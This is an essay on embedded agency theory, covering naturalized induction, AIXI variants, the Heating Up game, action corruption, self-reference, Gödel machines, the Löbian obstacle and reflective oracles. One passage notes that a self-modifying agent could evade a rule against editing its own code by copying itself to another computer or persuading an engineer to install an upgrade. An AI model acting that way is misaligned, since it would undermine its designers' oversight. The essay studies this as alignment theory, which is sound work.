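Induction here means learning to predict from past observations. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff gave the classic formal version in 1964, and AIXI builds on it. In Solomonoff's problem, an agent must predict the next bit that a separate environment will print. Its score depends on how accurately it predicts in every computable environment, with the environments weighted as in AIXI.

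Naturalized induction is the problem of induction for an agent that is part of the environment it predicts. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, argued that nobody yet knew how to state this problem properly. A full statement would have to specify the set of possible environments, represented as programs, but almost no programs contain any given agent, and there was no agreed definition of what it means for a program to contain one. Scoring the agent's predictions is also difficult when the agent can affect what it predicts. It is unclear, for example, whether it should get credit for building a new sensor, or for making its surroundings so dull that they are easy to predict. The theory would also need to give simpler worlds more weight without assuming that present-day physics is correct.

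Participants on LessWrong proposed that, in addition to physical hypotheses, which describe only objects and forces, the agent should have "bridge hypotheses" that link physical states to its experience. A robot's bridge hypothesis might be that it perceives a 1 whenever a certain photodiode lights up. AIXI has a single fixed rule of this kind, which is that it perceives whatever the environment's program prints. A robot that could learn its bridge hypotheses might work out that its perceptions depend on a camera on its left side. It could then protect the camera because it predicts that, if something crushed that side, its movements would no longer fit what was happening in the room.

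Some participants doubted that this needed a special theory. They argued that a capable learner will model itself whenever this improves its predictions, just as people who start out as intuitive dualists come to accept that drugs and injuries affect the mind. This is partly right, since AIXI can learn that the room contains a computer and that the computer gets warm. But Bayesian learning only redistributes weight among the hypotheses an agent starts with. All of AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as given, so no evidence can lead it to a hypothesis that predicts those actions.

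### Letting the environment compute the agent

In 2012 Orseau and Ring removed the separation between agent and environment altogether. They began by putting the agent's code and memory inside the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines what that program will actually be. Engineers might install an upgrade instead, for instance, or a fault might erase part of the code. At this stage a separate device with unlimited power still runs the program. Orseau and Ring then let the environment run it too, so that the agent has only as much time and memory as its world provides. They called the result space-time embedded intelligence, and defined the best agent as follows:

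$$\pi^*:=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}):=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the agent's initial program, which can be at most $\tilde l$ bits long, and $\pi_t$ is the program it has become by time *t*. The distribution ρ gives the probability of each next state, conditional on the earlier ones. The function *u* assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight placed on time *t*.

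The only choice in this formula is the initial program, and the formula averages over everything afterwards. Unlike AIXI's formula, it has no separate terms for actions and percepts. Orseau and Ring concluded that only the process that writes the initial program, such as a team of programmers, makes a genuine choice.

They illustrated the idea with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a pattern in a small square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as one part, its "heart", stays intact. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an unprotected heart has a 10% chance of being destroyed at each step, so it lasts ten steps on average. Another pattern of the same size has a mechanism that deflects most gliders, reducing the risk to 1% and extending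 the average to 100 steps. If every step counts equally, the second pattern is the better agent.

Neither pattern needs to contain a description of itself. Orseau and Ring stated that the best agent may or may not deal with self-reference, depending on what works best in its environment. The agent appears in a world model, ρ, but that model belongs to whoever evaluates the programs. This supports the objection from bounded optimality that perhaps only designers need to represent the agent's embedding. The formula also allows the world to damage the machine, which Russell and Subramanian's definition did not.

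Soares objected that the formula presupposes a solution to the hardest part of the problem. The user must supply ρ, which already has to express our beliefs about the environment, so he thought the formula explained little about naturalized induction. Orseau and Ring suggested starting from a universal distribution like AIXI's and biasing it with everything people know about the world, but they admitted that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter similarly wrote that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubted it was a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

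I think these objections limit what the formula explains but don't show that it is wrong. Given ρ, the formula ranks programs, and the ranking accounts for damage to the agent. It doesn't give a designer a way to find a good program, or an agent a way to learn ρ from inside the world.

Putting the agent in its own world model can cause new mistakes. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) considered Orseau and Ring's framework a better fit for the real world than the traditional one. But they used a model based on formal logic to show that an agent that reasons naively about its future versions may put off an important task forever. Today's version leaves the task undone because it concludes that tomorrow's version will do it, and tomorrow's version reasons the same way.

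### The Heating Up game

Soares designed the Heating Up game as a simple case in which being part of the world affects an agent's reward. The agent faces a box that contains ten prizes. It can take one prize with action P, or try to crack the box open and take all ten with action X. To crack the box, the agent has to reverse a hash, a function that is easy to compute but takes a great deal of computation to reverse. If a thermometer in the box detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys itself and all the prizes.

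| Heat from the agent's computation | Action P | Action X |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below the limit | 1 | 10 |
| Above the limit | 0 | 0 |

The agent's reward therefore depends on both what it decides and how it reaches that decision. An agent that overheats while trying to reverse the hash gets nothing, even if it gives up and settles for a single prize.

The standard formalism can't express this. Soares considered the intelligence measure of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which adds up an agent's rewards across environments:

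$$LH(A)=\sum_{M}2^{-\langle M\rangle}R_M(A).$$

*A* is the agent, *M* is an environment, ⟨*M*⟩ is the length of *M*'s program in bits, and $R_M(A)$ is the total reward that *A* earns in *M*. The environment receives only the agent's actions.

In the Heating Up game, two agents can both choose the correct answer, X, and get different rewards. One uses an efficient method, stays cool and gets 10. The other tries billions of possibilities, overheats and gets 0. Any environment *M* receives the same input, X, from both agents and must reward them equally, so no choice of *M* reproduces the game.

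One could write a special environment for the hot agent, in which X earns 0 and P earns 1, but it would be wrong for the cool agent. It would also be wrong for the hot agent if that agent could find the answer in some cooler way. Soares pointed out that whether an agent could compute X without overheating depends on its particular hardware and surroundings. Scoring the agent by what it could have done requires first finding it in the world and then deciding which other computations it could have performed. Emmy, the embedded agent in Demski and Garrabrant's account, has the same difficulty because she has no function from actions to outcomes.

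### Adding a heat sensor

The obvious repair is to let the agent measure its own temperature. A commenter called benjyhirsch suggested this on LessWrong, in reply to the post where Soares, under the username So8res, announced his paper *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015). Sensors could detect the heat from the agent's hardware and add their readings to its observations. The agent would then learn from experience which actions lead to which readings. If it later rearranged its sensors, it could learn to predict the resulting changes in its observations too.

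To save the prizes, the agent needs both a sensor and some way to compute less. Suppose it can issue four commands: search, rest, take P and submit X. In this invented version of the game, the computer starts at 20 degrees. Each search step warms it by one degree, each rest step cools it by one degree, and the box destroys itself if the temperature exceeds 50. The answer takes 40 search steps to find. An agent that searches without a break will lose everything at step 31. But if it searches for 25 steps, rests for 15 and searches for another 15, the temperature never exceeds 45 and it can collect all ten prizes.

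An ordinary environment program can express this version because its inputs now include the commands to search and rest, so the hot agent and the cool agent give it different inputs. The agent can learn the game much as it would learn a maze. Its world model need only contain the rule that searching raises the temperature, without a hypothesis about how the computer produces the agent's decisions.

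Soares, replying as So8res, accepted part of this. He wrote that an agent with a high Legg-Hutter score might succeed at the game if it had a heat channel, but that AIXItl almost certainly wouldn't. AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a certain length *l* and runs each for at most *t* steps per turn. Its total computation per turn is roughly *t* times 2 to the power *l*, and it can't decide to do less for a few turns. Even if *l* is only 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ programs. AIXItl could issue the command to rest, but it would still run all those programs to choose its next command. This is the regress of metareasoning again, except that the problem is the heat that deciding produces rather than the time it takes. Adding a heat channel works if choosing between commands gives off little heat compared with the search itself.

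Soares also thought the example was less important than the general problem. Other boxes might respond to the agent's electricity consumption or the noise of its fan, and each would need its own addition to the formalism. He wanted a set of universes, and a rule for embedding agents in them, so that any agent could be scored on problems where its physical form matters.

Another commenter, Pentashagon, proposed an agent without an action channel. It would consider environments that contain a machine running the agent's program, and its actions would be the side effects of that machine's computation. The agent could then choose between side effects such as giving off heat and dropping an anvil by choosing what to compute. Soares replied that AIXI without actions would only update its predictions, since no part of it manages side effects. He noted that the proposal resembled Orseau and Ring's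 framework, and said it still needed a distribution over environments and a way to consider computations that the machine could perform but won't, which is different from predicting the ones it will.

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), Cole Wyeth took a position closer to benjyhirsch's, arguing that the Heating Up game is not a very good example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn what accompanies them in the environment, including heat. If it doesn't control them, the game is somewhat unfair, because the agent has no way to stay cool. Even then, it can learn from similar situations to predict that it will heat up. Wyeth added that the details depend on which part of the system counts as the agent.

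Wyeth and Soares mostly answer different questions. Soares is right that the original game doesn't fit the formalism, and the repaired version fits only because it has more actions, but an agent with those actions can learn to play it well, as Wyeth says. The Heating Up game is therefore weak evidence that an agent needs to represent itself. Meta-actions are enough, as long as the designer provides the right ones and choosing between them doesn't produce too much heat.

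### When the world changes the action

Wyeth proposed a harder version, in which overheating affects the agent's own hardware and causes action corruption, meaning that the action carried out differs from the one the agent selected. In a simpler example, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave. As Wyeth puts it, AIXI "does not predict its own decisions, it plans them", so it would keep returning to these rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

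In an example with invented numbers, the robot can enter an irradiated room to close a valve, which is worth 10, or stay outside, which is worth 0. If it enters, it closes the valve with probability 0.6. With probability 0.4, the radiation corrupts the selected action and the robot opens the valve fully, which is worth −50.

An agent that plans its actions assumes that it will take the best one available once it is inside:

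$$V_{\text{plan}}=\max(10,-50)=10.$$

An agent that predicts its actions weights each one by its probability:

$$V_{\text{predict}}=0.6\times10+0.4\times(-50)=-14.$$

The planning agent enters, while the predicting agent stays outside. Both know what happens if the valve is open and what happens if it is closed, and they disagree only about what the robot will do. Entering is worthwhile if the probability of corruption is below one sixth, but the planning agent would enter at any probability.

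Experience doesn't correct the planning agent. Suppose it has entered ten times, closed the valve six times and opened it four times, for a total of −140. Its history records each opening as an action it took. The hypothesis that closing the valve earns 10 and opening it loses 50 fits all ten visits perfectly. Since the hypothesis takes the actions as given, the agent never has to explain why it opened the valve. It therefore enters an eleventh time, intending to close the valve.

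More computation can make the action more reliable, but the planning agent has no reason to use it. Suppose the room is less radioactive, with a 10% chance of corruption, and the robot can compute its action three times and go with the majority. If the errors are independent and the vote itself is reliable, the chance of a wrong action falls to 2.8%. The value of entering rises from 4 to 8.32, so the extra runs are worthwhile if they subtract 1 from the payoff. But the planning agent values entering at 10 with or without them, so it calculates the value of the extra computation as −1.

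An agent can handle these examples even if the robot doesn't appear in its world model, using a method that Wyeth and Hutter devised and Wyeth now calls "hardened AIXI". At each step, the agent recalculates what it would have selected at every earlier step, and uses those selections in place of the actions the robot carried out. Its history for the irradiated room then contains ten occasions on which it selected "close", six of which earned 10 and four of which lost 50. To the agent, the room looks unreliable. It learns that selecting "close" there is worth −14 on average, so it stays outside.

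Hardened AIXI can cope even if the corruption is systematic. If some fault always swaps two actions, it learns to select the one it doesn't want. Yet its hypotheses still take its selections as inputs and never compute the agent. In effect, it treats radiation as a faulty connection between itself and the robot. This is a real counterexample to the claim that handling action corruption requires self-representation. (Wyeth's later self-reflective AIXI instead predicts the actions along with the percepts.)

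But the method works only if the agent can recalculate its past selections correctly. If the radiation permanently alters the program that makes the selections, that program will also do the recalculating, and its answers may match the bad actions. Damage to the stored percepts would cause a similar problem. The agent also has to survive enough corrupted actions to learn the pattern.

### Ordinary acts that change the agent

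An argument from the LessWrong discussions is that no clear line separates an agent's decisions about itself from its other decisions. Whether changing a line of code would be good or bad is an ordinary question about the world, even if the code is the agent's own. If this is right, it would be hard to handle all these cases by giving the agent special rules for meta-actions, including edits to its own code, and ordinary rules for everything else.

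A chess program with a special rule against editing its own code could still write an improved copy and start it on another computer, or persuade an engineer to install an upgrade. A robot could open its own case with a screwdriver. Under the ordinary rules, these count as acts on the outside world, so the special rule never applies to them. Computation is also an act on the outside world, since an agent that chooses to search further also warms the room.

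To guarantee that it hands control only to an object-level procedure that follows its rules, even a well-designed meta-level would have to predict every ordinary action that might get around them. This would require it to predict the world at least as well as the procedure it supervises. Otherwise, the agent has to apply its ordinary reasoning about the world to itself.

Meta-actions let an agent manage its computation's effects on the world, provided that it can observe these effects and has a command that changes them. Examples are the repaired Heating Up game and a search that takes too long while a sandstorm approaches. Meta-actions are not enough to handle the world's effects on the computation, such as radiation, a falling anvil or an engineer's edit. A meta-action may still be the right response to such an effect, as the three runs and the majority vote were in the less radioactive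 room. But the agent must know that its choices are unreliable before it can see a reason to check them.

Wyeth's overheating case combines both directions, because the agent's search heats the hardware and the heat then corrupts the agent's actions. A planning agent that has a temperature sensor and can choose to rest can learn that a long search will bring the hardware to 90 degrees. It still won't learn that it makes bad choices at 90 degrees, so it has no reason to rest unless the heat does some other harm. Hardened AIXI could learn about the bad choices from a few hot days when its selections didn't match its results.

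An agent cannot learn from practice that an anvil falling on its computer would destroy it. Engineers could prepare a hardened agent by interfering with its computer in mild, reversible ways, to teach it to expect trouble when something disturbs its hardware. They would have to think of this in advance, and the agent would have to generalise from a loose wire to a falling weight. An agent whose world model included its own circuits as the source of its choices could infer the danger from what anvils do to other circuit boards.

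## How an agent can contain a model of itself: 2003 to 2016

An agent needs a model of itself inside its world model to infer, from what anvils do to other circuit boards, what an anvil would do to its own. A common objection is that no such model could fit. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states this as "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A fully detailed self-model would be as big as the agent itself.

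This objection mixes a claim about storage with a claim about time. A program can hold a complete description of itself, so the claim about storage is false. The claim about time, that a program can't work out what it will do any faster than by doing it, is true in general, though many particular programs are exceptions.

### Describing oneself

This two-line program, in the language Python, prints its own text exactly:

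```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a piece of text in which %r marks a gap. The second line fills the gap with a copy of the same text in quotation marks and prints the result. (\n starts a new line, and %% prints as a single %.) The output is exactly the two lines of the program.

A program can contain a description of itself without an infinite regress because it uses a single piece of text twice, once as a pattern and once as the material that fills the gap in the pattern. The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, his second recursion theorem, which states that for anything a program can do with a piece of text, there is a program that does it with its own text. A chess program could use this method to search its own code for errors, and it would be roughly twice as long as a version without the description. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein,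 Taylor and Christiano, 2015) notes that the method also lets someone write two programs that each have access to the other's code.

The objection is right about a running program's complete state, which includes everything in its memory. If the memory holds a million bits and any pattern can occur, a full record of the current pattern takes a million bits and leaves no room for anything else. But an agent seldom needs such a record, since it can look up parts of its memory as needed.

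### Predicting oneself

Suppose a chess program tries to predict its next move by running a copy of its own code. The copy begins by doing the same, so it runs another copy, which runs another, and none of them ever chooses a move.

A cleverer method won't work for every program either. Suppose someone supplies a subroutine that reads any program's code and predicts whether the program will go left or right. An agent can use it as follows:

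1. It obtains its own code by Kleene's method.
2. It runs the subroutine on that code.
3. If the prediction is "left", it goes right. If the prediction is "right", it goes left.

Whatever the subroutine predicts about this agent is wrong, and if the subroutine never finishes, it predicts nothing. So, by what logicians call a diagonal argument, no method that agents can run before they act will predict every agent correctly.

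The argument rules out only a general method of self-prediction that is both fast enough for the agent to use and certain to be right. An agent can still know a good deal about itself. For example, a chess program that always opens by advancing its king's pawn can easily prove that it will. An outside observer can also predict the contrary agent by running its code and waiting, provided the agent doesn't see the result.

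### The world that runs the agent

The time limit causes problems for agents that learn by considering possible worlds. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every computable environment, which takes unlimited computation. Soares described what happens if an engineer limits it to environment programs shorter than length *l* that run for at most *t* steps between turns.

To make a prediction, this bounded inductor runs all the candidate programs, which takes more than *t* steps per turn. The world that contains the inductor has to carry out those steps too, so it exceeds the limit and isn't among the candidates. The inductor therefore assigns probability zero to the world that runs it, and no evidence can raise that probability.

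Raising the limit *t* doesn't help. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that there are 1,000 candidates and *t* is a million steps, so the inductor takes up to a billion steps per turn. If the engineer raises *t* to two billion to include a world that can run this inductor, the new inductor takes up to two trillion steps, and a world that runs it is still over the limit.

The problem is time more than storage. An instruction to run every program up to a certain length for a certain number of steps is short, so the inductor could easily store a description of itself, but it can't run what it has described. Soares concluded that an embedded agent must reason about environments it cannot compute, which is a case of logical uncertainty. He wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed.

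### The Gödel machine

People often know what a program will do without running it. A programmer can prove that a sorting program works on every list, although she could never try every list. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, designed a machine that would apply this method to its own code. As Schmidhuber (2003) describes it in *Gödel Machines*, its initial software has two parts. One part deals with the environment, and could be any ordinary learning program. The other part searches for proofs that a change to the software would be an improvement. It works like this:

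1. The search starts from axioms. Some axioms describe the hardware, for example how the pointer to the next instruction advances. Others give the exact text of the initial software, including the proof searcher. The rest cover the environment, the laws of probability, the cost of each instruction and the utility function.
2. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. These programs can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record an observed part of the machine's memory, so they can't insert a false step.
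3. Such a program may also write a candidate for new software. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to the candidate at a time $t_1$ has higher expected utility than not switching.
4. If it finds one before $t_1$, the machine hands control to the candidate, which can overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The statement that the machine has to prove is

$$u[s(t_1)\oplus(b=1),\,Env(t_1)]\;>\;u[s(t_1)\oplus(b=0),\,Env(t_1)].$$

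Here $s(t_1)$ is the machine's own state, $Env(t_1)$ is the state of the environment, and *u* is the expected utility from then on. The machine runs the candidate if the bit *b* in its memory is 1, and carries on as before if *b* is 0.

One of Schmidhuber's examples is a machine in a world where pressing a lever always brings a reward. Its initial learning program is AIXItl, which goes through an enormous set-up phase before it acts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine exists for 1,000 steps, can press the lever once per step for a reward of 1, and would need 900 steps for the set-up. At step 50, the searcher proves that the machine should abandon the set-up and press the lever for the remaining 950 steps.

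If the machine finished its set-up, it could earn only 100. But the proof must also account for later switches, because a machine that carries on as before keeps searching and might find the same improvement at step 51. That would earn at most 949, so switching at step 50 is still better. Schmidhuber proved that every switch is globally optimal in this sense. The alternative to switching includes every switch the machine might make later, so a proof that switching is better covers those too.

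The Gödel machine's searcher can improve itself as well as the rest of the machine's software, because its own code is part of what it reasons about and the utility function counts the time that searching takes. The machine therefore doesn't need a second process to improve the first, a third to improve the second, and so on. Schmidhuber considered this one of the main advantages of the design.

The Gödel machine is the clearest hybrid of the two kinds of self-reference. It can replace its own search method, a meta-action that it justifies by proving a theorem about its own code and hardware. It derives what each computation does and what resources it uses from a description of its own processor, whereas in a metalevel decision process the designer supplies this information.

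Those axioms can describe damage. Schmidhuber noted that all physical hardware makes errors and suggested a version whose own steps are probabilistic. A robot with an axiom about how radiation flips bits could, in principle, prove that it should compute an action three times and use the majority result. This gives it an advantage over an agent that merely plans its actions, but only for hazards that the axioms cover.

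The slowness of the search is a serious weakness. The searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs, giving exponentially less to longer ones. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. A proof that this program could write in one second would take the searcher about three trillion years to produce. The search is optimal only in a sense that ignores constant factors, however large. Schmidhuber replied that the machine can remove such delays by improving its searcher, but it has to find the first improvement with the original searcher.

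The machine must also ignore any improvement that it couldn't prove even with unlimited time, including some that look obviously safe. Schmidhuber thought this shouldn't worry anyone, since people can't do much without a proof either.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose a formal system of proof can establish that *if* a statement *P* has a proof, *then* P is true. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, the system can then prove *P* itself. Demski and Garrabrant write it with a box that means "is provable":

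$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P.$$

Löb's theorem implies that the system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" only when it can already prove *P*. This is surprising because we would expect any sensible system to prove it for every statement. When *P* is "0 = 1", the claim amounts to saying that 0 = 1 has no proof, which means that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this claim would also prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

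In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the trouble this causes for agents that modify themselves, which they called the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares derived it the following year for an agent with a simple design. The agent has a fallback action that its designers consider safe, such as doing nothing. A component that the designers don't fully trust can suggest another action, along with a proof that this action is worth at least as much as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action only if the proof is valid.

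The designers have a good argument that this agent will never do worse than its fallback:

1. The agent takes either the fallback action or an action with a valid proof.
2. If there is a valid proof that an action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is.

Suppose the agent now considers building a successor with the same design, and looks for a proof that this is safe. It can prove step 1 by reading the successor's code. For step 2, let $\varphi(a)$ be the statement that action *a* is worth at least as much as the fallback. The agent needs to prove, for every action *a*,

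$$\Box\varphi(a)\to\varphi(a).$$

If the successor uses the same proof system as the agent, Löb's theorem implies that a system that could prove step 2 could also prove $\varphi(a)$ for every action. In the irradiated room, the fallback might be to stay outside, which is worth 0, while opening the valve fully is worth −50. The system would then prove that −50 is at least 0. A sound system therefore can't prove step 2, so the agent can't approve a successor that is exactly as trustworthy as itself.

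The same difficulty affects an agent that doesn't modify its code, since tomorrow's unchanged agent is also a kind of successor. Simulating the successor doesn't solve the problem if the successor is more intelligent than the agent. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, addresses this case, in which the initial agent has to reason reliably about future versions that may be far more intelligent than it is.

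Fallenstein and Soares argued that the Gödel machine meets the obstacle too. It can't prove that a new machine with the same axioms would be consistent. It also has trouble evaluating the option of not switching. If its axioms were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept a proof of anything, and could happen to switch to the best possible software later. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any switch is strictly better than continuing unchanged. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine can't prove.

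The lever is an exception to this argument. Software that misses a press at step 51 can't earn more than 949, whatever it proves afterwards, so the machine can compare its options without relying on any later proofs. Few real improvements have such an upper limit.

Adding step 2 to the agent's axioms, an obvious remedy, could let the agent put off an important task forever. Suppose the task is to press a button. An agent that uses only ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, can't prove that its later version will press the button, so it presses the button today. The obstacle thus prevents a real mistake, and a good solution would have to prevent it too.

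Fallenstein and Soares discussed two partial solutions. The first gives each successor a weaker proof system. System 7 can establish that whatever system 6 proves is true, system 6 can do the same for system 5, and so on, so an agent that starts with system 7 can justify only seven rewrites. The second uses an infinite sequence of systems, so the agent can always justify another rewrite. However, each system can establish the truth of what the next one proves only for statements of a restricted form, such as "at no time *t* has the AI destroyed the world", where a computer can check the condition for any given time. They showed that comparisons of long-run utility can take this form if the utilities are computable.

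Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs may do better. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to them, and sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time. But probabilities don't solve everything. Fallenstein and Soares reported that one earlier probabilistic system still allowed an agent to put off its task forever, in almost the same way as a system based on proofs. (Löb's theorem can also mislead an agent about its present choice, as in the five-and-ten problem.)

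### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used probabilities differently, to let programs predict each other. They began with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's code. If the first player is certain to choose heads, the second will predict this and choose tails, but then the first should predict that and choose tails as well. If each player tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes.

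A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether an ordinary program will ever stop, can't predict players that consult it, because they are no longer ordinary programs. Predicting them would take a stronger oracle, and predicting players that consult the stronger oracle would take a stronger one still. Meulemans and colleagues explain that a reflective oracle avoids this endless hierarchy because it answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle.

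A query to the oracle consists of a program *M* and a number *p* between 0 and 1. It asks whether the probability that *M* outputs 1 is greater than *p*. For programs that always stop and output 0 or 1, the oracle *O* must satisfy two conditions:

$$\Pr(M^O=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=1,$$

$$\Pr(M^O=1)<p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=0.$$

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

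That exception removes the paradox of the contrary agent. Let *M* be a program that asks whether it is more likely than not to output 1, and then outputs the opposite of the answer:

$$M^O=1-O(M,0.5).$$

If the oracle always answers 1, then *M* always outputs 0, so the answer should have been 0. If it always answers 0, then *M* always outputs 1, so the answer should have been 1. If it answers 1 with probability 0.7, then *M* outputs 1 with probability 0.3, which is less than 0.5, so the oracle should always answer 0. The oracle is consistent only if it answers 1 exactly half the time. *M* then also outputs 1 with probability 0.5, and at that value the oracle can randomise.

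*M* can use further queries to estimate its own probability of outputting 1 to any precision. For example, the oracle must answer 1 to the query (*M*, 0.49) and 0 to (*M*, 0.51), so the probability is between 0.49 and 0.51. But *M* can't predict its output on a given run, because that depends on a fresh random answer from the oracle.

An agent can also use the oracle to choose. In a simple case from Fallenstein and colleagues, action 0 brings $20 and action 1 brings $15. Say that these outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0.75. The agent constructs a program *E* that outputs 1 with probability

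$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}=\frac{0.75-1+1}{2}=0.375.$$

It then asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 0.5 and takes the action that matches the answer. The answer is 0, so it takes action 0 and gets $20. If action 1 were better, the probability would exceed 0.5 and the answer would be 1.

The program that describes the world here contains the agent's own program, so the agent represents itself in the full sense. The program may also contain other agents as ordinary parts of the environment. To compare its actions, however, the agent uses a second version of the world program, in which a fixed action replaces its own output. Fallenstein and colleagues assume the agent has this version, so they don't explain how an agent would find all the places in the world that depend on its choice.

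When two of these agents play Matching Pennies, the oracle's answers have to be consistent for both of them. If the second player chose heads with probability 0.6, the first would certainly choose heads, and then the second would certainly choose tails, contradicting the 0.6. The only consistent answers make both players choose heads half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is an oracle that produces it.

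No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, but a program can approximate one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a method that lists all possible queries and chooses rough answers to the first few. It checks these answers by running the programs the queries are about for a limited number of steps, then adds another query, allows more steps and makes the answers more precise. If it finds no consistent way to continue, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Each stage has only finitely many possibilities, so every answer eventually converges.

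This makes the oracle limit-computable, which means a computer can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right answer, but no one can tell how close the current guess is. It also means a reflective oracle can't be used to solve the halting problem, because its random answers contain too little information.

### The grain-of-truth problem

A Bayesian agent is guaranteed to learn about its environment only if its prior gives the true environment some probability. This condition, called a grain of truth, is hard to satisfy when the environment contains other agents that learn in the same way. For example, when two AIXI agents interact, neither has a hypothesis that fits the other, because AIXI considers only computable environments and is not computable itself.

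Small sets of strategies can satisfy the condition. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One such set contains the strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If a player believes that its opponent follows one of these, its own best strategy is also in the set. But adding "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's previous choice, puts the best strategy outside the set, as Leike and colleagues point out. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than anything it considers.

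Leike and colleagues used the reflective oracle to make the two equally powerful. Their version of AIXI, reflective AIXI, considers every environment that a program with access to the oracle can compute. It predicts each percept by averaging over these environments:

$$\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t},a_t).$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before time *t*, and $w(\nu\mid h_{<t})$ is the weight of environment ν given that history. Some programs may never produce an output, so the oracle fills in the missing probability. The agent then plans as AIXI does.

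The proof has two parts. First, a program with the oracle can compute the average ξ, so ξ belongs to the set that it averages over. Second, a program with the oracle can compute a best policy for any environment in the set, by the same method as in the choice between $20 and $15. An environment that contains other reflective AIXI agents is therefore also in the set, so every such agent has a grain of truth about the others.

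This is a striking result, but it only partly answers the criticism that AIXI is missing from its own world model. Reflective AIXI can consider a world that contains an exact copy of itself. Yet its environments still take its own actions as inputs, as the formula for ξ shows. If radiation corrupted its actions, it would plan to behave properly in the irradiated room just as AIXI does. (Later researchers used the same oracles for agents that predict their own actions.)

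A grain of truth does not guarantee good play either. Leike and colleagues gave an example in which two agents play Matching Pennies without knowing the rules. One always repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the time, although it could win every time by always playing heads. Both agents have a grain of truth, but each began with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would bring zero reward forever, so neither tries the departure that would correct this belief.

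Leike and colleagues' solution was Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes the agent explore. They proved that if all the agents do this, then for any margin, however small, the probability that each agent's policy is within that margin of the best reply to the others approaches 1 over time.

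Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, two of the 2016 paper's three authors, corrected and extended this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They wrote that the 2016 paper had not fully solved the original problem, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game and simply maximise expected utility, whereas the 2016 proofs concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling. The 2025 paper proves that ordinary Bayesian players also approach a Nash equilibrium when they repeat a known game. It extends reflective oracles from two symbols to any finite number and shows that all the strategies involved are limit-computable.

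So a single limit-computable set contains every computable strategy and the best replies of agents that are uncertain which strategy in the set they face. This refutes the claim that agents of equal power can't, even in principle, have consistent beliefs about each other. It doesn't provide a practical method, because nothing limits how long the approximations take to become accurate.

### Sharing an oracle

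Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, objected that all the agents must share the same oracle. This is a strong assumption because a game can have several equilibria, and different oracles can produce different ones. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each must steer to their own left or right. They crash unless both choose the same side. Under one reflective oracle, both drivers steer left, and under another, both steer right. If the drivers consult different oracles, each is certain that the other will choose the same side, but they choose different sides and crash.

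With a shared oracle, the drivers have in effect agreed on a side before they meet. Assuming a shared oracle therefore does not explain how players come to expect the same equilibrium, a question game theorists have long asked. In this simple game, agents that learn could recover from a mismatch between their oracles, since "always steer right" is an ordinary strategy to which each gives some weight. But in other cases, a program with one oracle may be unable to compute what a program with a different oracle will do. The agents then lose their grain of truth, meaning they no longer give any weight to each other's actual strategies.

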